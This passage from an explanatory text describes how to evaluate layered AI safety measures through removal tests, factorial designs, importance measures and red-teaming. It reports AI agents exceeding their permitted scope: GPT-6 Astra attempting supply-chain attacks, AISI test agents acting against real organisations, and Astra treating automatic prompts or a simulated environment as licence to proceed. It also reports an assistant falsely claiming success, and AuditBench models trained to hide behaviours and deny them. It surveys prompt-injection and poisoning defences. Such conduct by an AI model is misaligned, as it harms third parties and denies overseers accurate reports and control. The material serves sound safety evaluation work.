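Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined 19 published defences against prompt injection that combine several layers. In 16 of them, the developers measured what a layer contributes by removing or isolating components. Five tried another model in one of the positions, but none tried a constant answer. None reported what share of the inputs reaching a later layer were attacks, and only one clearly stated what happened to a deleted layer's inputs. The sample did not come from a systematic review, but it suggests that readers usually can't tell which version of "without" a published figure is based on.

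One of the 19, SafeHarness, has a layer in which a language model checks an input only after a text pattern has matched. The layer then raises a flag if either the pattern or the model finds a problem. Since the pattern has always matched by then, the model's answer can't affect the flag. The developers' own removal test deletes the pattern and the model together, so it can't reveal this. (The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which might still be useful.)

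Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend that anyone who publishes a removal test of a layered defence report three things:

1. What share of the inputs reaching the stage are attacks, how many of its inputs a "benign" answer can release, and how many of those are harmless.
2. How the testers switched the stage off, and which outcomes they counted as a block.
3. The results with the stage's answer fixed at "malicious" and then at "benign", and with a stronger component in its place if one exists.

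They also turned the constant answers into an automatic check that developers can run whenever they change the software. The check compares the stage with both constants and, if at least 25 harmless inputs are releasable, with random answers. If the stage does no better than a constant or random answers, the check flags it, and the developers must repair it or declare that they are keeping it for another reason.

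To test the check, they planted faults in 42 versions of the simulated cascade. One fault disabled the release rule, so the arbitrator's "benign" answers had no effect. The check detected this fault in all 42 versions, while a before-and-after comparison of the system's overall accuracy detected it in 20. A monitor of the arbitrator's own quality detected it in none, because the arbitrator still worked perfectly. That monitor was better at finding faults in the arbitrator itself.

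The check raised no flag in the 17 versions where a healthy arbitrator beat both constants, but it flagged the other 25 before anyone had planted a fault. Those flags were correct in that a constant would have done about as well there. A developer would still have to investigate each one, and some of the stages might be worth keeping for inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

### How the rest of the system reacts

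A removal test measures the combined effect of losing a measure and of how the other parts respond. When BARBICAN's arbitrator was off and its inputs were allowed, a later stage that normally double-checks allowed requests blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 inputs again. Under fail-closed deletion, the default rule blocked most of them instead. Both results are correct for the system tested, but a developer should test the system that would actually run if the measure were gone.

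Removing a measure can also change the model's behaviour. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an assistant that carries out tasks in a company's business software. They switched off three safety layers together: one that hides actions the user has no permission to take, one that checks that an action's details are complete and valid, and one that asks the user to confirm. With the layers on, the assistant completed 23 of 25 tasks without any unsafe changes, but with them off it completed only 17. The layers' specific error messages had helped the model correct its mistakes, and without those messages it retried blindly or claimed success when it had failed.

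With the layers off, the assistant also attempted three unauthorised actions, and the business software's own permission checks stopped them. Two other errors, both changes to the wrong record, got through because the user had permission to make such changes and the data were valid.

These three blocked actions show why a log of which layer stopped each action can't replace a removal test. In the full system, the log would show the outer permission layer stopping unauthorised actions, although the software behind it would have rejected at least these three. Sohail and Haider left removing single layers to future work, so their results don't show which of the three layers the assistant needs.

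Staff who review suspicious conversations may also react if they know that a filter is off, reading more carefully during the two-week test than they would for a year. The reduced package then looks safer than it would be in use. A developer can keep reviewers from knowing which arm of the test they are working on, or at least record how much time they spend on each. The result should include reactions that would continue after the measure was gone, such as that of a permission check in the software, but not those that occur only because of the test.

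### Tests with a safeguard switched off

Testers often switch a safeguard off to see what a model can or will do without it. Such a run measures the model together with any remaining protections. Testers can learn what the safeguard contributes only if they repeat the run with it on.

In a prominent example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in which it was allowed to attack only certain simulated networks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the model instead tried to slip malicious code into outside software, known as a supply-chain attack. Astra tried this in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios.

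OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this behaviour, were off in every run. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it, but they did not do a matched run with them on. With the classifiers on, the rate might have been close to zero or close to 29%. If the threshold is well below 29% in situations like these, the test supports the claim that Astra's training alone is not enough. We can't tell from it whether OpenAI's package needs the classifiers, or whether the package is sufficient with them. In the invented example, this is like knowing that trained refusals alone let through 80 attempts without having tested A + B.

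The same report does include a matched test of a much simpler measure. For ten scenarios in which Astra had often misbehaved, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. This is strong evidence that the sentence reduces attacks in those scenarios when the classifiers are off. The difference could be much smaller with the classifiers on, because they might stop most of the 26 attacks even without the added sentence.

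The runs also lacked a human supervisor. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic message always told it to continue and use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The existing runs therefore can't show how much human approval contributes. To measure that, the testers would need matched runs with a person who could say no.

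Astra sometimes noticed that its environment was simulated and gave this as a reason to go ahead, so the rates may be different in real use. A matched comparison is less vulnerable to this problem than a single rate, but only if noticing the simulation affects both arms about equally.

The same caution applies to a later AISI test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were disabled, and the network had no security team to respond. The result is evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show how often an attacker using the public product would succeed against a company with a security team.

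### Running the test safely

A removal test makes a system less safe, so the tester has to make sure that nothing outside the test depends on the missing measure. AISI learned this from its own security tests. Its *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in those tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had disabled some of the safety filters and given the agents access to the open internet. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions, the testers had meant the agents to attack only a simulated network. But they hadn't explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

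In the Astra test, Souly and colleagues used simulated targets, with other language models producing the responses to Astra's commands, and Astra could not reach any real network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the internet was off in the December test. A setup error still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than the testers intended. Testers should therefore check the isolation before they switch off any safety measure, and the isolation should not depend on the measure being tested.

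Sohail and Haider ran their assistant in a copy of the business software isolated from real customer data. The switches that bypass the safety layers were off by default, so a tester who forgot to set them would leave the protections running. They recorded every proposed, blocked and completed action, and checked the database for unauthorised changes after each trial.

A company shouldn't test a measure by removing it from a live service. Real users would bear the harm, and attackers who noticed the gap could exploit it before the test ended. The results would also be poor, because the company would see each request under only one condition. Instead, it can send recorded requests through a test copy of the package, once with the measure and once without. The requests have to run through the whole copy each time, because recalculating the outcome from the old logs assumes that the other measures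 would have behaved as they did before, and the test is partly meant to show how their behavior changes.

### When two measures back each other up

Testing measures by removing them one at a time can lead to a dangerous decision even when every result is correct. In the invented example, the tests show that the package doesn't need either filter as long as the other stays in place. A manager who acts on both results will remove both filters and leave the company far over its threshold.

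The same thing happens inside language models. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that disabling a single part that contributes to refusals doesn't stop the model from refusing, because the rest of the network compensates. Testing each part in turn would make all of them look unnecessary.

The company can avoid the worst mistake, dropping both filters, by repeating the removal test after every change. Once it has dropped either the input filter or the output filter, the next test will show that the other is now needed, so which filter it keeps depends on which it drops first. To learn beforehand that it can drop either filter but not both, it has to test the package with both removed.

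## Testing combinations to find which measures can replace one another

A *full factorial test* runs every combination of the available measures, from none to all, against the same attacks. Testing three measures takes eight runs, and the first table of the invented example shows the results of one such test. One of the eight runs has both filters off, a combination that is never tested when measures are removed one at a time.

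A tester can find the minimal sufficient packages in three steps:

1. Mark every package that meets the threshold.
2. Cross out each marked package that contains a smaller marked one. The rest are minimal.
3. Sort the measures. A measure in every minimal package is indispensable, and a measure in only some of them is replaceable. If a measure is in none of them, no company needs it at this threshold.

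### Defences tested in every combination

Such tests are rare. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences and list only one whose developers tested all subsets of its layers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for chatbots that look up documents before answering. Layer 1 screens the user's message. Layer 2 scans the retrieved documents and tells the model not to take instructions from them. Layer 3 checks the answer. The figures are averages over three language models.

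| Layers in force | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| 1 | 44.2% |
| 2 | 51.8% |
| 3 | 38.6% |
| 1 + 2 | 31.5% |
| 1 + 3 | 26.7% |
| 2 + 3 | 22.4% |
| 1 + 2 + 3 | 11.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that layering is necessary and that no two layers are enough. But as in the invented example, the answer depends on the threshold:

| Highest acceptable success rate | Minimal sufficient packages | Status of layer 1 |
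|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 alone; 1 + 2 | Replaceable |
| 30% | 1 + 3; 2 + 3 | Replaceable |
| 25% | 2 + 3 | Never needed |
| 15% | 1 + 2 + 3 | Indispensable |

At 40%, it takes two layers to replace layer 3, so a search for one-to-one substitutes would miss this option.

The paper also claims, incorrectly, that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects. Separately, the layers cut the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, while together they cut it by 60.1. They could not have cut it by more than 79.6 points, because the rate started at 71.4%. The layers do perform better together than they would if they failed independently. Multiplying their failure rates predicts a success rate of 17.3%, but the measured rate was 11.3%.

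The figures have other problems. Layer 1 acts first, so any harmless query it blocks alone should also be blocked in the full framework. Yet the reported false alarm rate is lower for all three layers (4.8%) than for layer 1 alone (5.1%). The attacks listed by source add up to 2,240, but the paper's dataset table gives 2,840. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to read a factorial test than as evidence about these layers.

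*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests eight combinations of three defense layers in a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The attacker plants documents containing wrong values, such as the width of an escape stair. The retrieval layer discards passages from documents that are not on an approved list. The graph layer checks the system's network of extracted facts against known values. The generation layer withholds answers that it can't confirm from the cited evidence. The study registered its hypotheses and thresholds in advance and ran each combination three times.

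Every package that included the retrieval layer or the generation layer met He's threshold for attack success, so the minimal sufficient packages were each of those layers alone. By that standard, the two layers can replace each other. But the generation layer met the threshold mainly by refusing to answer, as the share of attacked questions that the system answered correctly shows:

| Other layers in force | Without the generation layer | With it |
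|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 4.6% |
| Graph | 44.9% | 6.9% |
| Retrieval | 85.7% | 19.4% |
| Retrieval + graph | 84.3% | 16.7% |

If the top claim also required correct answers to 80% of attacked questions, the retrieval layer would be necessary, and any package that included the generation layer would fail.

The retrieval layer's contribution depended heavily on which other layers were present. It added 43.5 percentage points of accuracy to the undefended system, but only 9.7 to a system that already had the other two layers. Removing it only from the full package would have shown just the 9.7-point effect. The graph layer changed accuracy by less than 3 points in any combination, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of the undefended system.

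A factorial test can't show what a missing measure would have done. A few attacks succeeded despite the retrieval layer, and in two cases that He examined closely, the false claim had reached the model through the graph's summaries, which none of the layers inspected. The study covered one system with one model, so the effects may be larger or smaller in others.

Some developers instead add layers in a fixed order and measure the result after each addition. *MutMem* (2026) did this with defences for an AI agent's long-term memory. Without the defences, the agent selected planted entries for 94 of 100 targets. A layer of signed labels removed all the planted entries from the selection, which left nothing for a later layer to withhold. The test therefore gave no estimate of how well that later layer works. Testing whether it could replace the labels would require running it with the labels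 off.

A group of measures may also be an adequate substitute for one purpose but not another. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter alone stopped every leak of secret information in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour let some leaks through, but the worst scored 0.10 for severity. Each of those defences alone had allowed leaks that scored 0.9 or more. The stack could therefore replace the filter only for a company that tolerates minor leaks.

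### Getting by with fewer runs

A full factorial test, which tries every combination of measures, takes 2ⁿ runs for n measures. Ten measures take 1,024 runs, or about a million attempts if each run has 1,000. Shortening the runs saves money but risks underestimating how often a combination fails. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but in 3.8% over 277 rounds.

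The tester can skip many runs if adding a measure never makes a package worse. Any package that contains a sufficient one is then also sufficient, and any part of an insufficient package is also insufficient. In the invented example, once the tester finds that the two filters (B + C) fail together, they don't need to test either filter alone or the model with no measures. Five runs are enough to classify all eight packages. But results from He show that adding a measure can make a package worse when the claim also requires useful answers.

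For a longer list, a tester can run the full package and every version with one or two measures missing. For ten measures, this takes 56 runs (1 + 10 + 45). These runs would reveal any pair of measures that can replace each other, as the two filters can, but not groups of three.

Statisticians also use *fractional factorial designs*, which run a balanced selection of combinations. Half of the invented example's eight runs could be A, B, C and A + B + C, so that each measure is on in two runs and off in two. The estimated effect of trained refusals (A) is the average number of harmful completions with A minus the average without it:

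(80 + 6)/2 − (20 + 24)/2 = 43 − 22 = +21

This estimate implies that trained refusals cause 21 extra harmful completions per 1,000 attempts, but in the full table they prevent 89 on average. The half design is wrong because it can't separate the effect of A from the interaction between B and C, which is how much one filter's effect changes when the other is on. Larger fractional designs do better. For ten measures, a standard design with 128 runs can estimate the average effect of every measure and the interaction of every pair, as long as interactions among three or more measures are negligible. Such designs can narrow down a long list, but measures that replace one another interact strongly, so the tester should still test every combination of the final candidates.

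Even if the tester already knows which routes to harm each measure blocks completely, finding the smallest package that blocks every route can be hard. This is the *set cover* problem, and its yes-or-no form ("is there a package of at most k measures that blocks every route?") is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) uses set cover to prove that a related problem is also NP-complete: choosing at most k sources of information that together let a guard decide correctly whether to allow an AI agent's action. For ten measures, however, a computer can check all 1,024 packages in an instant, so the effort of running the attacks matters far more than the difficulty of the search.

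Testing many packages also makes it more likely that an insufficient one will pass by chance. If 200 insufficient packages are just over the threshold, up to 10 of them could be expected to pass a test at 95% confidence. A developer who picks the cheapest package that passed should therefore test it again with new attacks before relying on it.

### Importance measures from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have to decide which of a plant's thousands of pumps, valves and cables matter most. They rank them by *importance measures*, which they calculate from a model of how accidents could happen. Let R be the current risk, R⁺ the risk if a particular component has certainly failed, and R⁻ the risk if that component never fails. Three common measures are:

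- Birnbaum importance = R⁺ − R⁻
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R⁻) / R
- Risk achievement worth (RAW) = R⁺ / R

Birnbaum importance is the difference in risk between the component's worst and best states. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the current risk that would disappear if the component were perfect. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which risk rises when the component fails, so testing the package with a safety measure removed gives that measure's RAW directly.

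| Measure (invented example) | R⁺ | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained refusals) | 15 | 15 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B (output filter) | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C (input filter) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1.3 |

Here R is 6, the figure for the full package. R⁻ is zero for all three measures because a perfect version of any one would stop every attack. Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore 1 for each. It can differ between measures only if there are several routes to harm and some measures don't guard all of them.

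The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.69, adopted in 2004, lets plant operators sort components by their significance for safety and exempt the less significant ones from some special requirements, such as those for quality assurance. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote the guidance, NEI 00-04. A component is a candidate for the significant group if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2. For *common-cause failures*, in which several components fail for the same reason, the RAW cut-off is 20. A panel of plant experts makes the final decision and also considers defence in depth.

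In the invented example, only trained refusals would count as significant by RAW alone, while all three measures would by Fussell-Vesely importance. Neither cut-off shows whether the company needs a measure, because neither depends on its threshold. A measure is needed within the full package if its RAW is at least the threshold divided by the current risk, which is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the full package allowed only 4 harmful completions, the company could lose a measure with a RAW of 2 and still meet its threshold, because the number of harmful completions would rise only to 8.

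Ranking components one at a time, like removing them one at a time, can miss measures that back each other up. Each filter has a RAW below 2, but losing both multiplies the risk by 13.3 (80/6). Under NEI 00-04, analysts partly guard against this by multiplying the failure rates of all the less significant components at once, typically by 3 to 5, and checking that the total risk stays acceptable. The rule also requires safety-related components in the less significant group to remain able to perform their functions. An AI company could similarly test a replaceable filter less often instead of removing it.

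### Dividing the credit

Another way to score measures is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine adding the measures to the package one by one. Each gets credit for the improvement when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order. If v(S) is what a set of measures S achieves, the value for measure i among n measures is

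s(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of measures in S. In the invented example, harm prevented is 400 minus the number of harmful completions. Trained refusals prevent 320 when they arrive first, 12 when they follow the output filter, 15 when they follow the input filter, and 9 when they arrive last. Arriving first or last has a weight of one third each, and the two ways of arriving second have a weight of one sixth each, so

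s(A) = 320/3 + 12/6 + 15/6 + 9/3 ≈ 114

The tester could instead give a package 1 if it meets the threshold and 0 if it does not.

| Measure (invented example) | Credit for harm prevented | Credit for passing |
|---|---|---|
| A (trained refusals) | 114 | 2/3 |
| B (output filter) | 141 | 1/6 |
| C (input filter) | 139 | 1/6 |

The only indispensable measure ranks last when measures are scored by harm prevented. Most of each measure's score comes from the orders in which it is added first, when there are still 400 harmful completions to prevent, so the score mainly reflects how well the measure works alone.

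Trained refusals get the most credit for passing, but this credit still doesn't show which measures the company needs. If the threshold were fewer than 7 harmful completions, only the full package would pass, so every measure would be indispensable. If it were fewer than 16, any two measures would pass, so none would be indispensable. Each measure gets exactly one third of the credit either way. An average over all orders can't distinguish the two cases because it combines packages the company might deploy with packages it never would.

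*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each known attack helps a developer who builds defences from it. It notes that researchers often need to choose a subset of attacks, and treats that as a separate problem from ranking attacks individually. Choosing a set of safety measures is also a separate problem from ranking them individually. Shapley values might help a company divide a research budget, but it should use the table of packages to decide what to deploy.

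### The rule for combination drugs

Since 1971, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required evidence about each active ingredient in prescription drugs that combine several. The FDA's *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans* (21 CFR 300.50) allows a combination when "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects" and the doses make it safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need it. According to the Federal Register (2015), an ingredient can also qualify by making the main one safer, more effective or harder to abuse. A separate rule for drugs sold without a prescription adds that combining the ingredients must not make any of them less safe or effective.

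The FDA's draft guidance *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) recommends factorial trials where feasible. In a factorial trial of two drugs, researchers randomly assign patients to the combination, either drug alone, or standard care. Three groups may be enough if one drug does nothing by itself. Researchers can also start with all the groups and drop any that look futile, so that fewer patients receive a poor treatment.

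The guidance warns that early results can mislead. A drug combination might shrink tumours even though one of the drugs contributes nothing to long-term survival, or reduces it. Counting blocked prompts can mislead testers of AI safety measures in a similar way, because many of those prompts would have failed anyway.

"Contributes" is a weaker standard than "needed". In the invented example, removing any measure from A + B + C increases the harm, so the full package would meet the requirement that each measure contribute, even though it isn't minimal. To prove that the two filters contribute, the company would need to run larger removal tests on them.

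AI measures are easier to test than drugs in one respect, because a tester can send the same attack to every package, whereas a patient in a trial usually receives only one of the treatments. But AI tests also face two problems that drug trials don't, because attackers can read the test reports and a model can change after its release.

The drawbacks of an unnecessary component also differ between drugs and AI safety measures. Every extra drug exposes patients to side effects, which is a good reason to require a benefit from each one. An extra filter has drawbacks too, but it can serve as a backup. A standby filter that switches on only when the main filter fails would contribute nothing in a test where the main filter works, so a rule copied from drug regulation would exclude it.

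### Keeping a replaceable measure

To decide whether a spare measure is worth keeping, the company has to consider how the other measures might fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone discovers a trick that defeats the input filter (C) completely. The company's options then look like this:

| Package (invented example) | Harmful completions if C works | If C is defeated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
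| A + B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| A + C | 9 | 80 | 16.1 |
| A + B + C | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |

The expected figure for A + C is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 80 = 16.1 harmful completions per 1,000 attempts. Adding the output filter to A + C prevents 3 harmful completions per 1,000 without this risk and an average of 9.9 with it. With the risk included, the filter's RAW within the full package rises from 1.5 to 2.6, slightly above that of trained refusals. The expected figure for A + C would be under 10 only if the chance of defeat were below about 1.4%.

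An average also doesn't show how bad the worse case is. With A + C, the company would probably see 9 harmful completions per 1,000 attempts, but there is a one-in-ten chance it would see 80. With the full package, it stays under its threshold in both cases.

This benefit depends on the two filters not being vulnerable to the same trick. If each had an independent 10% chance of being defeated, the full package would allow 7.2 harmful completions on average. If a single trick could defeat both and had a 10% chance of being discovered, the average would be 13.4, which is over the threshold. This is another reason to choose a spare that works by a different mechanism. A company that can't afford to run both filters could keep the second one installed and tested but switched off, though it would then have to notice quickly when the first one failed.

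### Measures that make a package worse

All these calculations assume that adding a measure doesn't increase harm. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents acting as operators in a safety-critical control room. In one setting, a full set of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that the guardrails react only to structured outputs, such as requests for an action, and that Haiku produced more of its harmful output as ordinary prose. This could explain why the guardrails didn't help with Haiku, but not why attacks succeeded more often when they were on.

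If a measure can do harm, adding it to a sufficient package may make the package insufficient, so the tester can't skip runs by assuming that larger packages are safer. The tester also can't show that a package is minimal just by removing each measure on its own, because removing two together might leave a sufficient package even if removing either one alone does not. The package also needs a new test when the model changes, since a different model can reverse a guardrail's effect.

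Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety measure can do harm even when it works as intended. Their example is a climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk lets her climb higher first, so she falls further. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
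3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

They conclude that we shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. They add that even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, random fluctuations would put harm ahead at some point. These arguments give reason to doubt that anyone can rule out failure forever, but they don't show that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues also rely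 on analogies, such as hitting an ever smaller bullseye, rather than evidence about how fast safety and danger grow.

Others challenge the second premise by accepting that failure will come but seeking to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and that measures meant to limit damage may also delay failure. But they concede that some measures are good at both delaying failure and limiting damage. Handles fixed to the cliff help the climber go higher, and she can also grab them as she falls. A sandbox may be such a measure, because it limits what an AI agent can reach if other protections fail.

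A third group objects to the focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it saves 2,000 people. They agree that we should save the village, but doubt that AI is similar, because the example assumes that the later attacks will happen regardless. People might also learn from a failure and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but this assumes that one fall doesn't change how the next climb goes, which is the point in dispute.

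A factorial test can't detect the effect they describe, because it keeps the model the same in every run. Suppose another invented company will release a powerful new model if it has an output filter, and will otherwise keep its old model. On either model, the filter reduces harmful completions from 80 to 8 per 1,000 misuse attempts, but each harmful completion from the new model does 20 times as much damage as one from the old model. The new model with the filter therefore does twice as much damage as the old model without it (8 × 20 = 160, against 80). To find this out, the company has to compare the systems it would actually release. It also has to record on the claim sheet that "without the filter" means keeping the old model. The company could instead add the filter to the old model, which would reduce the damage to 8, so the filter makes things worse only if the company uses it as a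 reason to release the more dangerous model.

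## Judging red-teaming and other measures that supply evidence

A developer can test an output filter by switching it off, but this test doesn't work for red-teaming. The red team finishes its work before the package is in use, so dismissing the team at that point would not change the model's answers. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, states that red-teaming is "not in and of itself a mitigation". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise argues that red-teaming measures security without improving it. Red-teaming, benchmarks, audits and other measures that supply evidence lower risk only when they lead to repairs or a decision not to deploy.

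"Without red-teaming" therefore means the package that the developer would have released if the exercise had not happened. A developer who keeps the old version can measure part of the difference by running both versions on the same attacks. Suppose the red team in the invented example finds that the output filter ignores the end of long answers, and that fixing this lowers harmful completions under A + B from 14 to 8 per 1,000 misuse attempts. The fix makes the package sufficient, but it is harder to tell whether the company needed the red team, because a routine check might have exposed the same fault before release.

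### Needed for safety, or needed to claim it

Red-teaming is necessary for a system to *be* safe if, without it, the developer would have released an insufficient package. It is necessary for anyone to be *justified in calling* the system safe if the other evidence would not support that claim. Either condition can hold without the other, as two versions of the invented example show.

In one version, the red team finds the fault with long answers and the company repairs it. An outside laboratory then runs enough new attempts to put the upper confidence bound below 10. That test justifies the claim even to someone who has never heard of the red team, so the red-teaming was necessary for safety but not for justifying the claim.

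In the other version, the filter read long answers properly from the start, so the package always allowed 8. The red team attacks it for a month and finds nothing to repair, and nobody else has tested the whole package. The exercise doesn't make the package any safer, but without it the company would have no grounds for claiming this level of safety.

Red-teaming and other measures that supply evidence can contribute both to safety and to the claim that the package is sufficient. We have to trace what their findings changed to judge how much they contribute to safety. Their support for the claim depends on how much a result should change the mind of someone who doesn't yet know whether the package is sufficient.

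### The chain from scope to decision

| Link | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nobody tries an attack that the claim covers | Compare the attacks tried with each line of the threat model |
| Finding | The team tries the attack but misses the flaw | Plant known flaws and count the share found; compare two independent teams |
| Report | Engineers can't tell what went wrong | Ask an outsider to reproduce the flaw from the report alone |
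| Repair | Nobody fixes the flaw | Count the reported flaws that have a fix in the released version |
| Retest | The fix covers only the reported prompts | Attack the repaired version with new cases |
| Decision | The company releases the system whatever the result | Keep a record of the decisions that results changed |

Suppose, in the invented example, that 80% of the flaws lie within the red team's scope. The team finds 70% of those and reports 95% of what it finds clearly enough to act on. Engineers fix 75% of the reported flaws, and 80% of the fixes hold up against new attacks. Each percentage applies only to the flaws left from the previous step, so we can multiply them to find that the exercise removes 32% of all the flaws. If the team found 90% of the flaws in its scope, the total would rise to 41%. If engineers fixed every reported flaw instead, it would rise to 43%, so the company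 might do better to hire engineers than testers.

The scope of a red-teaming exercise limits the evidence it can supply. In a guide to red-teaming tools, CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Lockpicks help them test the locks, but a bank worried about a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault should give them personnel files instead. Software tools restrict testers in a similar way. CSET examined 23 of them and found that most of those that run tests send a fixed series of prompts, which may not show how a system behaves over a long exchange. A team with such a tool could not resolve the open defeater on the invented claim sheet, which is that every test attack was a single message.

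Time limits can also narrow the scope of red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Any line of the threat model that nobody attacked should count as untested, however many attacks the team made elsewhere.

### Planting flaws

A developer can estimate what share of flaws a red team finds by planting some. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was also trained not to admit it. An automated investigator, run by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in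 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, in which another model wrote varied texts for the tested version to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Some tools produced useful clues when tested alone but did not help the investigator, which sometimes made little use of them or couldn't separate the clues from noise. A developer should therefore plant flaws and test whether the whole procedure finds them. Testing filters alone is a poor guide to how a package performs for the same reason.

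Success also depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. The share of planted flaws found is a good estimate of the share of real flaws found only if both kinds are about equally hard to find. Nobody can check this directly for flaws that are still unknown, so a developer should plant both easy and hard flaws and report the results separately.

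The investigator always made ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would flag a model that had nothing hidden in it. Measuring false alarms requires decoys, such as the harmless but dangerous-looking code that *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) included in a small program with nine planted security flaws. In its stricter scoring, AI agents got credit only if they cited the flawed lines or produced an input that crashed the program.

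Counting reports is a poor substitute for such checks. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models each made 18 attempts to find known software bugs. Kimi K2 produced the most candidate reports (21) but found none of the target bugs, while GPT-5.5 produced 16 and found the target bug in 5 attempts.

Testers must also confirm that the planted flaws are present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 passed. This does not overturn the success rates above, because they come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the unmodified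 Llama model did.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a worse case. Its software removes passwords and other secrets from the records of AI agents. An early draft reported that the software caught every planted secret, but the two scenarios behind that figure contained no secrets. A third scenario contained one, which the software missed in all ten runs because it matched none of the 14 patterns the software looks for. After the developers repaired the test, the software caught all 14 planted credentials in every run. This result is still weak evidence of how well it catches secrets in other formats.

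### Estimating what two teams both missed

A developer who can't plant realistic flaws can have two teams search separately and compare their lists. If the second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, it probably found about half of all the flaws. Ecologists use this reasoning, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish in a lake. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws are on both lists, then

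total number of flaws ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams in the invented example find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. The company has to keep both lists to make this estimate, since the teams' totals alone don't show the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), on quality control in manufacturing, notes that knowing the overlap should also make estimates more precise.

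If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026) uses a corrected version by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

total number of flaws ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

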